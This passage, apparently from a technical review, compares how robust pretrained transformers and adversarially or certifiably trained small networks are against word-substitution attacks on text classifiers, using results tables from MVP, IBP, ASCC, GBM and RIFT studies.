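Raman and colleagues thought two explanations were plausible. The first is that training adjusts the encoder to suit the new output network while that network's weights are still close to random, which may distort features learned in pretraining. The second is that filling a blank resembles the pretraining task, so fine-tuning fits better with what the model can already do. They tested both by changing one part of the method at a time. The figures below are again accuracy under TextFooler.

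| Version of RoBERTa-base | BoolQ, % | AG News, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Without the 768 × 768 random layer | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Answer words scored at the opening marker, with no new layers | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Output layer fitted before the encoder trains | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| The same, with a 768 × 768 random layer put back | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
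| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| MVP, four templates, unrelated names as answers | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no pretraining | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| MVP, one template, no pretraining | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Without pretraining, MVP has no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. It scores slightly lower, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. Adding a template and reading the answer from a blank therefore improves robustness only when the network is pretrained.

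The random layer does seem to reduce robustness. Removing it raised accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News. Fitting the output layer first, while the encoder stayed fixed, worked about as well, and putting a random layer back removed part of the gain. The pretrained encoder can therefore be more robust than ordinary fine-tuning makes it. Raman and colleagues write that the version with the random layer put back beat ordinary fine-tuning by over 10 points, but their figures show at most 5.7. They also write in their introduction that adding random parameters to MVP sharply reduces its robustness, but their ablation results include no such test.

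The evidence for the second explanation is weaker. Raman and colleagues point out that MVP with four templates is more robust than ordinary fine-tuning without the random layer, and they attribute the remaining gap to MVP's match with pretraining. But averaging predictions from four templates is itself a defence. With one template, MVP reaches 35.9% on BoolQ, slightly below the 37.4% for fine-tuning without the random layer. On AG News, MVP with one template is about 2 points above fine-tuning without that layer. Raman and colleagues also tested each of the four BoolQ templates alone and got between 35.9% and 38.5%, so a better choice of template would not change the BoolQ result much.

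About half of MVP's 14.7-point gain on BoolQ thus appears only when it averages several templates, and the rest is no larger than the gain from removing one layer. The test without pretraining can't distinguish between the two explanations either. Both predict that MVP's advantage will vanish in a random network, which has no pretrained features to distort and no pretraining task to match.

The meaning of the answer words has little effect on MVP's robustness. When Raman and colleagues used "jack" and "john" for the two BoolQ answers, accuracy under attack fell by less than a point. With unused slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary as the answer words, it was 41.2%. The nonsense template "Ruby emerald ___" gave 36.8%, within the range of the sensible templates. MVP's robustness therefore doesn't come from the model knowing how words like "true" and "false" relate to the text. With enough labelled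 examples, the model can learn to associate any word with a label. Using four answer words per label helped a little, raising accuracy under TextFooler to 46.1% on BoolQ and 54.0% on AG News.

### Adversarial training on top of better-preserved pretraining

In Raman and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised accuracy under TextFooler more for MVP, which preserves more of the pretraining, than for ordinary fine-tuning on three of four datasets. The gains were 3.8 points for fine-tuning and 6.9 for MVP on SST-2, 4.8 and 11.2 on AG News, and 12.3 and 25.5 on DBPedia. On BoolQ, fine-tuning gained slightly more, 10.8 points compared with 9.3 for MVP. This suggests that pretraining and adversarial training protect a classifier in different ways, since otherwise adversarial training should help MVP less.

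Training on altered vectors therefore corrects errors that MVP does not. Even with both methods, TextFooler changed 42.6% of the classifier's correct answers on SST-2 and 35.6% on BoolQ.

A theoretical result from a much simpler setting supports the same conclusion. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that classify points from overlapping bell-shaped clusters, using examples supplied with the input. Ordinary pretraining can't reach the best possible robustness in this setting, even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining can if the network is deep enough, but it may lower accuracy on unattacked inputs. The theorem shows that more ordinary pretraining need not eventually produce full robustness, but it doesn't predict how RoBERTa will behave, because these networks don't process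 text.

### Other ways to preserve or vary pretraining

*Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (Han, Pang and Wu, 2021) preserved BERT's pretraining more directly. It froze all the original layers and trained only small added layers called adapters, which add a learned correction to the original model's internal vectors. It trained the adapters first to fill in blanks in the task's own texts and then to predict the labels. On SST-2, the PWWS attack succeeded less often against this model than against a fully fine-tuned BERT. Adapters are also new parameters, so new parameters may do little harm when the pretrained weights can't change to accommodate them, but this evidence comes from one attack on one dataset. Dong and colleagues also tried to preserve pretraining, by changing adversarial fine-tuning to reduce forgetting.

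Prompts seem to protect less when there are few labelled examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on 64 examples per label for six language tasks. They tested it on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts, checked for validity by people, that includes changed sentences and human-written examples as well as word substitutions.

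A method that used one prompt raised average clean accuracy from 66.2% to 81.4% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples, but it raised accuracy on AdvGLUE only from 50.9% to 51.3%. Averaging models trained with four different prompts gave 57.2% on AdvGLUE. This fits the MVP results, where much of the benefit on BoolQ also required several templates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training data had the highest AdvGLUE accuracy, 59.3%. It lost 35.3% of its clean accuracy, compared with 36.9% for one prompt and 27.2% for four.

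The same paper contains a rough test of better pretraining, since BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have nearly the same design and size (334 and 355 million parameters). After identical few-shot training on SST-2, BERT scored 89.8% on ordinary sentences and 29.9% on altered ones, while RoBERTa scored 93.5% and 58.8%. But AdvGLUE uses the same texts for every model, so the alterations weren't tailored to these particular classifiers. When Raman and colleagues attacked ordinary fine-tuned models directly with TextFooler, the gap was much smaller, with success rates on SST-2 of 58.3% against BERT-base and 57.1% against RoBERTa-base. Yoo and Qi also found that which of the two models is more robust depends on the attack, so it is doubtful that RoBERTa's longer pretraining gives much protection against an attacker who can query the classifier.

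### How pretraining might protect a classifier

One proposed mechanism is that pretraining gives synonyms similar vectors in context. If swapping "film" for "movie" barely changes the representation of a review, the output layer receives nearly the same input and is unlikely to change the label. Word vectors such as GloVe also place synonyms close together, but only for words in isolation. A pretrained encoder can also use the surrounding sentence, so even an unusual synonym may not change the representation much.

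Hsieh and colleagues measured something close to this. Let $z$ be a model's vectors for the original text and $z_{\text{adv}}$ its vectors for the text with one word changed. The relative shift

$$\frac{\lVert z - z_{\text{adv}} \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

averaged 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT under the attack that tries to keep the sentence vector close. They gave no figure for the unpretrained network, so the difference could come from BERT's architecture.

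In fact, Hsieh and colleagues explain it by architecture alone. In an attention layer, the influence of word $j$ on word $i$ depends on a score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the words' vectors and $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are learned matrices. Changing word $j$ by $\Delta x$ alters only one of the scores that any other word $i$ uses. If the vectors spread evenly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and $\lVert \Delta x \rVert \le \delta$, the expected size of this change is at most $C\delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $C$ depends on the two matrices. In a high-dimensional space most words therefore barely register the change. In a recurrent network, a changed word alters every state after it.

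Hsieh and colleagues' argument relies on the strong assumption that the vectors are evenly spread, and they observed that the change does spread through the text in later layers. Their argument also applies to any attention-based network, with or without pretraining. Raman and colleagues' unpretrained RoBERTa has the same attention layers as the pretrained one, yet TextFooler defeated it on 85% of the news articles it had classified correctly, so any protection the architecture gives is not enough against an attacker who can change several words.

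The other mechanism concerns rare words, which attacks tend to insert. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the average natural logarithm of this count was 6.9 (roughly 1,000 occurrences) for the original words and 5.0 (roughly 150) for the replacements. The 5.0 average excludes replacements that never occurred in the training data, and including them lowers it to 4.4.

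Other work also found that attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) gives the example of "annoying" becoming "galling", and reports that human attackers do this too, though the difference is smaller than for automated attacks. *Less is More* (2023) extends the observation from single words to sequences, since a substitution can also produce a rare combination of common words.

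A classifier trained only on labelled reviews may have seen "galling" a handful of times, or never. A pretrained encoder has probably seen it in many contexts and can treat it more like "annoying". Mozes and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms, without searching for damaging ones, accuracy on IMDB dropped by about 6 points for RoBERTa, 13 for a CNN and 18 for an LSTM. Under the PWWS attack, RoBERTa kept 41.0% accuracy, the CNN 10.2% and the LSTM 1.6%. However, these models differ in architecture as well as pretraining.

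Pretraining doesn't remove the weakness. Mozes and colleagues also replaced rare words in the attacked reviews with more common words of similar meaning, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. Some of this recovery comes from undoing the attack, as when PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and the defence changed it back. But the size of the recovery suggests that RoBERTa still has trouble with words that were rare in its fine-tuning data, however often they appeared in pretraining. Hauser and colleagues found that adding data resembling the attacks to BERT's training prevented many of the errors, as one would expect if ordinary fine-tuning covers such words poorly.

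Coverage of rare words can't be the whole explanation, because models pretrained on more text aren't always more robust. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) found pretrained transformers far more robust than earlier models to test texts that differ from the training data. It also notes that BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion tokens, while GloVe vectors can come from about 840 billion. Even the smaller GloVe set in the 2019 TextFooler tests used 6 billion, twice as many as BERT. If coverage of rare words were enough, the CNN and LSTM in those tests should have been as robust as BERT. What BERT learned about words in context probably matters too, although none of these experiments measures that directly.

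### Contrary evidence from mislabelled training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, but they tested noisy training labels rather than word-substitution attacks. They flipped a share of the labels in the SST-2 and IMDB training sets, trained ten models on the result and measured accuracy on unaltered validation texts.

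The paper reports that flipping 30% of labels lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 80.4% for the transformers as a group, but only from 86.3% to 82.9% for the LSTMs. These group figures don't match the paper's results for individual models. The 94.3% equals the average of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, while the 80.4% is the result for BERT-base alone. Averaging all three transformers both before and after the flip gives a fall from 93.3% to 85.7%, compared with 86.1% to 82.3% for the two LSTMs. The transformers still lose about twice as many points, but they remain more accurate on average. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each score about 88% with the flipped labels, well above either LSTM.

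The robustness score that Mishra and colleagues use favors models whose accuracy changes little, even if that accuracy is low. A simple model that sums word vectors scores best despite having the lowest accuracy on clean data, 80.8%. Their results show that pretrained models can fit wrong labels, but a classifier's response to bad training labels is weak evidence of how it will respond to a synonym in a test review. The result also does not hold for pretraining in general. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found that pretraining helped image classifiers against both corrupted labels and adversarial inputs.

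## Adversarially trained LSTMs and CNNs against undefended BERT

A developer could also skip BERT's pretraining and train a small network specifically to withstand word substitutions. If that network withstands an attack better than a BERT without such training, robustness training matters more than pretraining and size combined, at least against that attack.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs and CNNs on IMDB reviews to withstand word substitutions. The attacker may replace every word in a review with any of its allowed substitutes, which are mostly the same as in the Genetic attack. This gives the median review about $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to check one by one.

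Giving all synonyms the same vector would make the classifier immune to synonym substitutions, but chains of synonyms link too many words. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique from computer vision that calculates limits on a network's output without trying the altered texts one by one. Take the two-word review "great film", and let each word's vector be a single invented number. The attacker may replace "great" (2.0) with "good" (1.2) or "fine" (0.6), and "film" (0.1) with "movie" (0.3) or "picture" (−0.2). Whatever the attacker does, the first number $x_1$ stays within [0.6, 2.0] and the second, $x_2$,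 within [−0.2, 0.3]. Suppose the classifier computes

$$s = 1.5\,x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$$

and labels the review positive when $s > 0$. The original scores 2.4. For the lowest possible score, take the bottom of the interval where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative, which gives $1.5(0.6) - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. This is still above zero, so all nine versions of the review are provably positive.

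For any linear layer with weights $a$ and bias $b$, whose inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the output lies within

$$a^{\top}\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a|^{\top}\frac{u-\ell}{2},$$

or $1.4 \pm 1.3$ in the example. A deeper network repeats this layer by layer. An LSTM also multiplies uncertain values together, so IBP computes the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and largest.

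The resulting intervals always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two units in a network both copy $x_1$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP treats the two units as independent and gives [−1.4, 1.4]. Real word vectors make the intervals wider still, because the smallest box around a word's candidates contains many points that correspond to no word.

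Certified training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst score the intervals allow:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{worst}}.$$

With the standard cross-entropy loss, the example review has an ordinary loss of 0.09 and a worst-case loss of 0.64, so moving "fine" closer to "great" could still lower the worst-case loss by much. Jia and colleagues let the network learn such moves by adding a trainable layer that transforms the GloVe vectors before IBP computes the boxes. Without this layer, they couldn't train a CNN to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

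They compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training review. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. "Certified" is the share of reviews for which IBP proves that no allowed combination of substitutions causes an error.

| Training | CNN, Genetic attack, % | CNN, certified, % | LSTM, Genetic attack, % | LSTM, certified, % |
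|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 64.7 | 63.0 |

An attack can miss errors, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, while the certificate is a lower limit. For the certified CNN, the two are less than a point apart, so a better search over the same candidates could lower accuracy by less than a point. IBP certified the 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the Genetic attack took over three hours.

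Random copies rarely contain the most damaging combinations of words, and even training on 64 of them per review did not bring the CNN close to the certified one. When the attack changed the ordinary CNN's answer, the model had previously had more than 70% confidence in the right label in 92% of cases, compared with 14% for the certified CNN. The attack therefore succeeded against the certified CNN mostly on reviews that were already difficult for it to classify.

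### The comparison with BERT

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared several defences under both the Genetic attack and PWWS. Their own method, ASCC, replaces IBP's box with the convex hull of the candidates' vectors, meaning all the weighted averages

$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

ASCC trains against substitutions in the convex hull of the candidate words' vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the candidates lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is the line segment between them, while the smallest axis-aligned box around them is the whole square. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the candidates. During training, gradient steps find the weights that most increase the model's loss, and an extra term favours weights concentrated on one real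 word. ASCC is a form of adversarial training and does not certify robustness.

The last row below gives undefended BERT's accuracy from Dong and colleagues' paper on fine-tuning, which also tests defended versions of BERT.

| Model and training | CNN, Genetic, % | CNN, PWWS, % | LSTM, Genetic, % | LSTM, PWWS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.0 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Vector changes of limited length, in any direction | 36.7 | 46.2 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
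| Substitutions estimated from gradients | 51.2 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Certified training (IBP) | 75.0 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| ASCC | 78.2 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| *Undefended BERT* | *38.1 (Genetic)* | *40.7 (PWWS)* | | |

The BERT figures come from a different paper, but the conditions match closely. The fine-tuning paper takes its candidate sets from the same source as Jia and colleagues and the ASCC paper, uses the same population size and number of iterations for the Genetic attack, and applies the language-model filter to that attack but not to PWWS. Each paper tests 1,000 random IMDB reviews, though possibly not the same ones. The best defended networks lead BERT by 35 to 41 points, while sampling could account for only a few points and BERT's results varied by only 1 to 3 points between training runs.

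So a small network trained against the attacker's substitutions is far more robust to them than an undefended BERT. Without defences, BERT is much more robust than a CNN or LSTM, as it was under TextFooler. Data augmentation with random synonyms, the simplest defence Jia and colleagues tried, brings both small networks to within about 5 points of undefended BERT under the Genetic attack.

Large gains in this table, however, come only from training on substitutions or on regions built around them. Training on vector changes in any direction, which needs no synonym list, leaves the LSTM well below BERT and the CNN only roughly level with it.

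On SNLI, where the attacker may change only the second sentence, a bag-of-words model with certified training beat undefended BERT under attack, even though it just adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. It scored 75.0% under the Genetic attack and 72.1% under PWWS, while BERT scored 40.1% and 19.4%.

Much of the robustness seems to come from the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues initialized an LSTM with ASCC-trained vectors and then trained it normally, it still had 73.4% accuracy under the Genetic attack. Pretraining may protect BERT partly by giving synonyms similar vectors, and ASCC produces a similar effect directly for the synonyms on its list.

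### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified training lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, while BERT scores about 92% on IMDB. Which model classifies more reviews correctly therefore depends on the share $p$ of reviews that come from an attacker using the Genetic attack. The certified CNN averages $81 - 6p$ percent and BERT about $92 - 54p$ percent, so the CNN is more accurate overall only when $p$ exceeds roughly 23%.

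Jia and colleagues found that the certified CNN underfit its training data. It classified only 86% of the unaltered training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary CNN scored on new reviews, and it still underfit when they made it deeper or wider.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports a defence without this cost. Its method uses a growth bound matrix (GBM) $M$, whose entries limit how fast each output $F_i$ of a network can change with each input number $x_j$:

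$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right| \le M_{ij} \;\text{ for every input, so }\; |F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which pushes the network to react less to any change. The paper derives the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a state space model that processes text in sequence. Its successor, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), covers only LSTMs and CNNs and adds a penalty on curvature, or how quickly those rates of change vary.

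The table gives their IMDB results. ATFL is adversarial training with a fast gradient-based attack, and SEM transforms the input text before classifying it.

| Training | CNN clean, % | CNN Genetic, % | CNN PWWS, % | LSTM clean, % | LSTM Genetic, % | LSTM PWWS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 89.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 66.8 | 63.6 | 85.1 | 75.5 | 72.2 |
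| SEM | 87.6 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 84.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| GBM | 90.2 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| S-GBT (converted) | 79.4 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 76.1 |

The last row needed converting because Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on reviews the model classified correctly beforehand, so their CNN can score 83.0% under the Genetic attack but only 79.4% on unaltered reviews. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy under attack of about 66% on all reviews. The other rows are identical to those in the 2025 paper and appear to count all reviews, since the IBP figures are close to Jia and colleagues' own. When both are measured on all reviews, the newer method seems no better than GBM on IMDB, and for the CNN it is about 11 points worse under the Genetic attack.

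Both papers also describe attack results as certified accuracy. The 2025 paper claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and the 2026 paper claims 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic dataset. Both numbers are the same as accuracies the papers report under the PSO attack, and surviving one attack does not prove that a classifier is robust to others.

GBM's high robustness with no loss of clean accuracy would be important if it holds up, particularly because its penalty uses no synonym list, but there are reasons for caution. For the CNN, the matrix contains only the sizes of the filter weights, so the method is in effect a penalty on large weights. The penalty also leaves out the final layer, so a CNN could halve its filter weights and biases, double its output weights and make exactly the same decisions with half the penalty. The method was also much weaker on S4, which kept 49.4%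 accuracy under PWWS.

These results are harder to compare with BERT's 38.1% and 40.7% than the ASCC paper's results are. The 2025 and 2026 papers describe their candidate substitutes as neighbours in ordinary GloVe space, where antonyms can lie close together, and their undefended CNN does worse than the one in the ASCC paper.

### Attacks that go beyond the list

The main objection to the defended networks' lead is that most of these defences assume the developer knows the attacker's synonym list, whereas a real attacker can use any word. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* makes this criticism of certified methods in general, although its own results suggest that attacker and defender shared a list in its experiments too. IBP's accuracy is almost the same under the Genetic attack, PWWS and PSO, which would be surprising if each attack had used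 its usual source of synonyms.

*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tests this more directly on SST-2. It applies certified training to a CNN and an LSTM, using the word-substitution list from Jia and colleagues, then attacks both models and an undefended BERT with Genetic and BAE. Genetic uses the same kind of list, while BAE draws on a masked language model and can choose words outside it.

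| Model | Genetic success, % | BAE success, % |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, undefended | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| LSTM, undefended | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| CNN, certified training | 23.0 | 64.4 |
| LSTM, certified training | 24.0 | 61.0 |
| BERT, undefended | 41.0 | 61.5 |

Under the Genetic attack, the certified networks are clearly harder to fool than BERT, even allowing for the sample of only 100 sentences. Under BAE, tested on 872 sentences, certified training still helps both networks a little, by about 7 points over no defence, but only enough to match BERT. BERT also starts from higher clean accuracy, 92.7% compared with about 82% for the small networks before certified training, so it probably classifies more of the attacked sentences correctly.

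BAE's success rate somewhat overstates how vulnerable classifiers are, because some of its replacements change the meaning of the text. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, BAE changed "a bad high school production" to "a great high school production", and the changed label counted as a success even though a classifier should change its answer in that case.

A certificate also applies only to the texts it was computed for. Zhang and colleagues searched near each test sentence for another sentence whose predicted label changes when one word is swapped for a listed synonym. The new sentence had to read naturally but could differ in meaning from the original. By changing 1.3 words on average, they found such a sentence for 96.0% of test sentences with the certified CNN, 77.5% with the certified LSTM and 98.7% with undefended BERT, so the LSTM keeps some of its advantage. Some of these cases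 are not real errors, because human judges gave the same sentiment before and after the synonym swap for only 71% of the sentences found this way, compared with 85% for original sentences.

### Why the bounds did not scale to BERT

Zhang and colleagues did not include BERT with certified training because they knew of no effective method for it. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. If each layer only doubled their width, 12 layers would make them 4,096 times as wide. The worst-case score would then be too low to certify any text, and training on it would give the network little useful guidance.

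Jia and colleagues suggest that the same problem affected their LSTM, where the intervals can widen at each step of a long chain of calculations. The LSTM had a lower certified accuracy than their CNN, even though it had only one recurrent layer. Yang and colleagues say that such methods are also hard to scale to large networks because of the computation required. In the growth-bound experiments, one pass through the IMDB training data with IBP took 5 seconds for a CNN and nearly 5 minutes for an LSTM.

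More careful bounds had allowed certified training of a three-layer transformer against up to six substitutions. Zhang and colleagues also attacked this model, and the Genetic attack succeeded on 56.0% of sentences and BAE on 71.6%. Both attacks fooled it more often than they fooled undefended BERT, so certified training did not make up for its lack of pretraining and depth in this case.

Randomised smoothing, the approach behind SAFER, avoids the problem of depth because it derives its guarantee from the classifier's predictions on the altered copies, not from what happens inside the network. It can also lower clean accuracy. In the tests in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

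## Adversarial training of BERT and RoBERTa

The previous comparison was between defended small networks and undefended BERT. Dong and colleagues, whose fine-tuning paper supplied the figures for undefended BERT, also trained BERT and RoBERTa with ASCC, the convex-hull defence, and attacked them under the same conditions. They call this training adversarial fine-tuning. As with the small networks, the defence uses the same synonym list as the attacker.

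### Results on IMDB and SNLI

The table gives accuracy on IMDB in percent. Three of the methods extend adversarial fine-tuning to keep the model closer to its pretrained state. The weight penalty raises the loss as the weights move away from their pretrained values. Mixout resets a random share of the weights to those values at each training step. RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning) is Dong and colleagues' own method.

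| Fine-tuning | BERT clean | BERT Genetic | BERT PWWS | RoBERTa clean | RoBERTa Genetic | RoBERTa PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial | 74.6 or 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial + weight penalty | 76.6 | 73.9 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial + Mixout | 77.8 | 75.4 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 70.6 | 63.9 |
| RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

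The paper gives two clean accuracies for the adversarially fine-tuned BERT. The higher one is more plausible, because the lower one, 74.6%, would be below the same model's accuracy under the Genetic attack.

Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 37 points, far more than the 4 to 5 points by which RoBERTa led BERT under both attacks after ordinary fine-tuning. After adversarial fine-tuning, with or without RIFT, RoBERTa trailed BERT by 4 to 5 points.

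On SNLI, RoBERTa kept its lead and extended it.

| Fine-tuning | BERT clean | BERT Genetic | BERT PWWS | RoBERTa clean | RoBERTa Genetic | RoBERTa PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

Dong and colleagues don't explain the reversal on IMDB. They changed RoBERTa's tokenizer, which normally splits rarer words into pieces, to produce one token per word. RoBERTa therefore received text in a form it had not seen in pretraining, but it still led on SNLI with the same change.

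The two models may also have ended up with different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. With RIFT on IMDB, the Genetic attack changed about 1% of BERT's correct answers and about 13% of RoBERTa's, but BERT misclassified more than a fifth of the reviews before any attack. Both models were trained with the same weight on robustness, and a different weight for RoBERTa might have closed the gap between them.

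On IMDB, the small networks from the previous comparison kept 76% to 79% accuracy under the two attacks with the same defence. The adversarially fine-tuned BERT scored 3 to 9 points lower, and RIFT doesn't close the gap. The results come from separate papers, and Dong and colleagues cut each review to 300 tokens for BERT, so the order could change in a direct test. Still, these results don't suggest that BERT's pretraining helps on IMDB once both kinds of model train against the attacker's list.

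The evidence that pretraining protects classifiers is stronger on SNLI. BERT scores 75.7% and 72.9%, about the same as the bag-of-words model with certified training, but RoBERTa scores 7 to 8 points higher.

RIFT lowers BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by about 15 percentage points, so BERT with RIFT classifies more reviews correctly than undefended BERT only if more than about 27% of the reviews come from an attacker using the Genetic attack.

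### The forgetting argument

Neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes this worse. The altered inputs look unlike the pretraining text, so fitting them moves the weights further from their pretrained values. Adversarial fine-tuning also needs several times as many passes through the data, which gives the weights more time to drift.

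They add that forgetting what was learned in pretraining does more harm to an adversarially trained model. Such models tend to overfit their training data, and general knowledge of language from pretraining should counteract that. A model also needs some of this knowledge, such as which words mean nearly the same thing in context, to resist substitutions.

The researchers' evidence for the drift is the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained ones, relative to the size of the weights. On IMDB, this distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning. The final distance was also larger when they emphasized robustness more.

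A growing distance doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything useful, since weights can move a long way without much effect on the output. Dong and colleagues make this point when they criticise earlier remedies, and their results support it. The weight penalty, which targets the distance directly, lowered accuracy under the Genetic attack by 0.5 to 1.4 points for both models on both datasets. Under PWWS, it raised accuracy by about a point on IMDB and lowered it slightly on SNLI.

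### What RIFT adds to the loss

RIFT tries to preserve what the model computes and leaves the weights free to move. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and trains the classifier's output vectors to retain information about the copy's output vectors. For a text with label $y$, let $s$ be the vector that the model being trained computes for the original text, $\hat s$ its vector for an altered version, and $q$ the label probabilities it derives from a vector. The loss is

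$$-\log q(y \mid s) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big) \;+\; \alpha L_{\text{info}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the model gives the right label a high probability.

The second term penalises the model for changing its probabilities when a review is altered, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original review and 0.6 for the altered one, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. Dong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 on IMDB, so this adds 2.3 to the loss, while the first term adds only 0.1 if "positive" is right. With this weighting, a model can lower its loss by becoming less responsive to words in general, which may be why clean accuracy falls so much.

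Here, ASCC searches for the altered version that changes the model's probabilities the most. It doesn't use the true label, because inputs altered using the label can contain clues to it, and the model could learn to rely on those clues instead of the text.

The first two terms make up adversarial fine-tuning, and RIFT adds the third. It works like a matching exercise. Take $N$ training texts that all have the same label, and let $t_i$ be the frozen copy's vector for the $i$-th original text. Given the trained model's vector $\hat s_i$ for the altered version of a text, the task is to pick out $t_i$ from among all the $t_j$:

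$$L_{\text{info}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,\, t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(\hat s_i,\, t_j)}}.$$

The score $f$ passes both vectors through small trainable networks, takes the cosine similarity of the results and divides it by 0.2. With three reviews and similarities of 0.8 for the right match and 0.2 and 0 for the others, the scores are 4, 1 and 0. The right match then gets a probability of 94%, and the loss is 0.07. If fine-tuning had erased everything about the three reviews except their shared label, the model could do no better than guess, and the loss would be $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

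Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Dong and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the two models' vectors, given the label, is at least $\log N - L_{\text{info}}$. Lowering the loss therefore raises the lower bound on how much the classifier retains. This bound can never exceed $\log N$, so larger batches allow a tighter one.

All the texts in a batch share a label to avoid a conflict between the first and third terms. The third term, the matching exercise, also pushes different texts' vectors apart. If a batch mixed positive and negative reviews, the third term would spread all their vectors evenly over the space, while the first term would pull them into two groups.

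### How much RIFT helps

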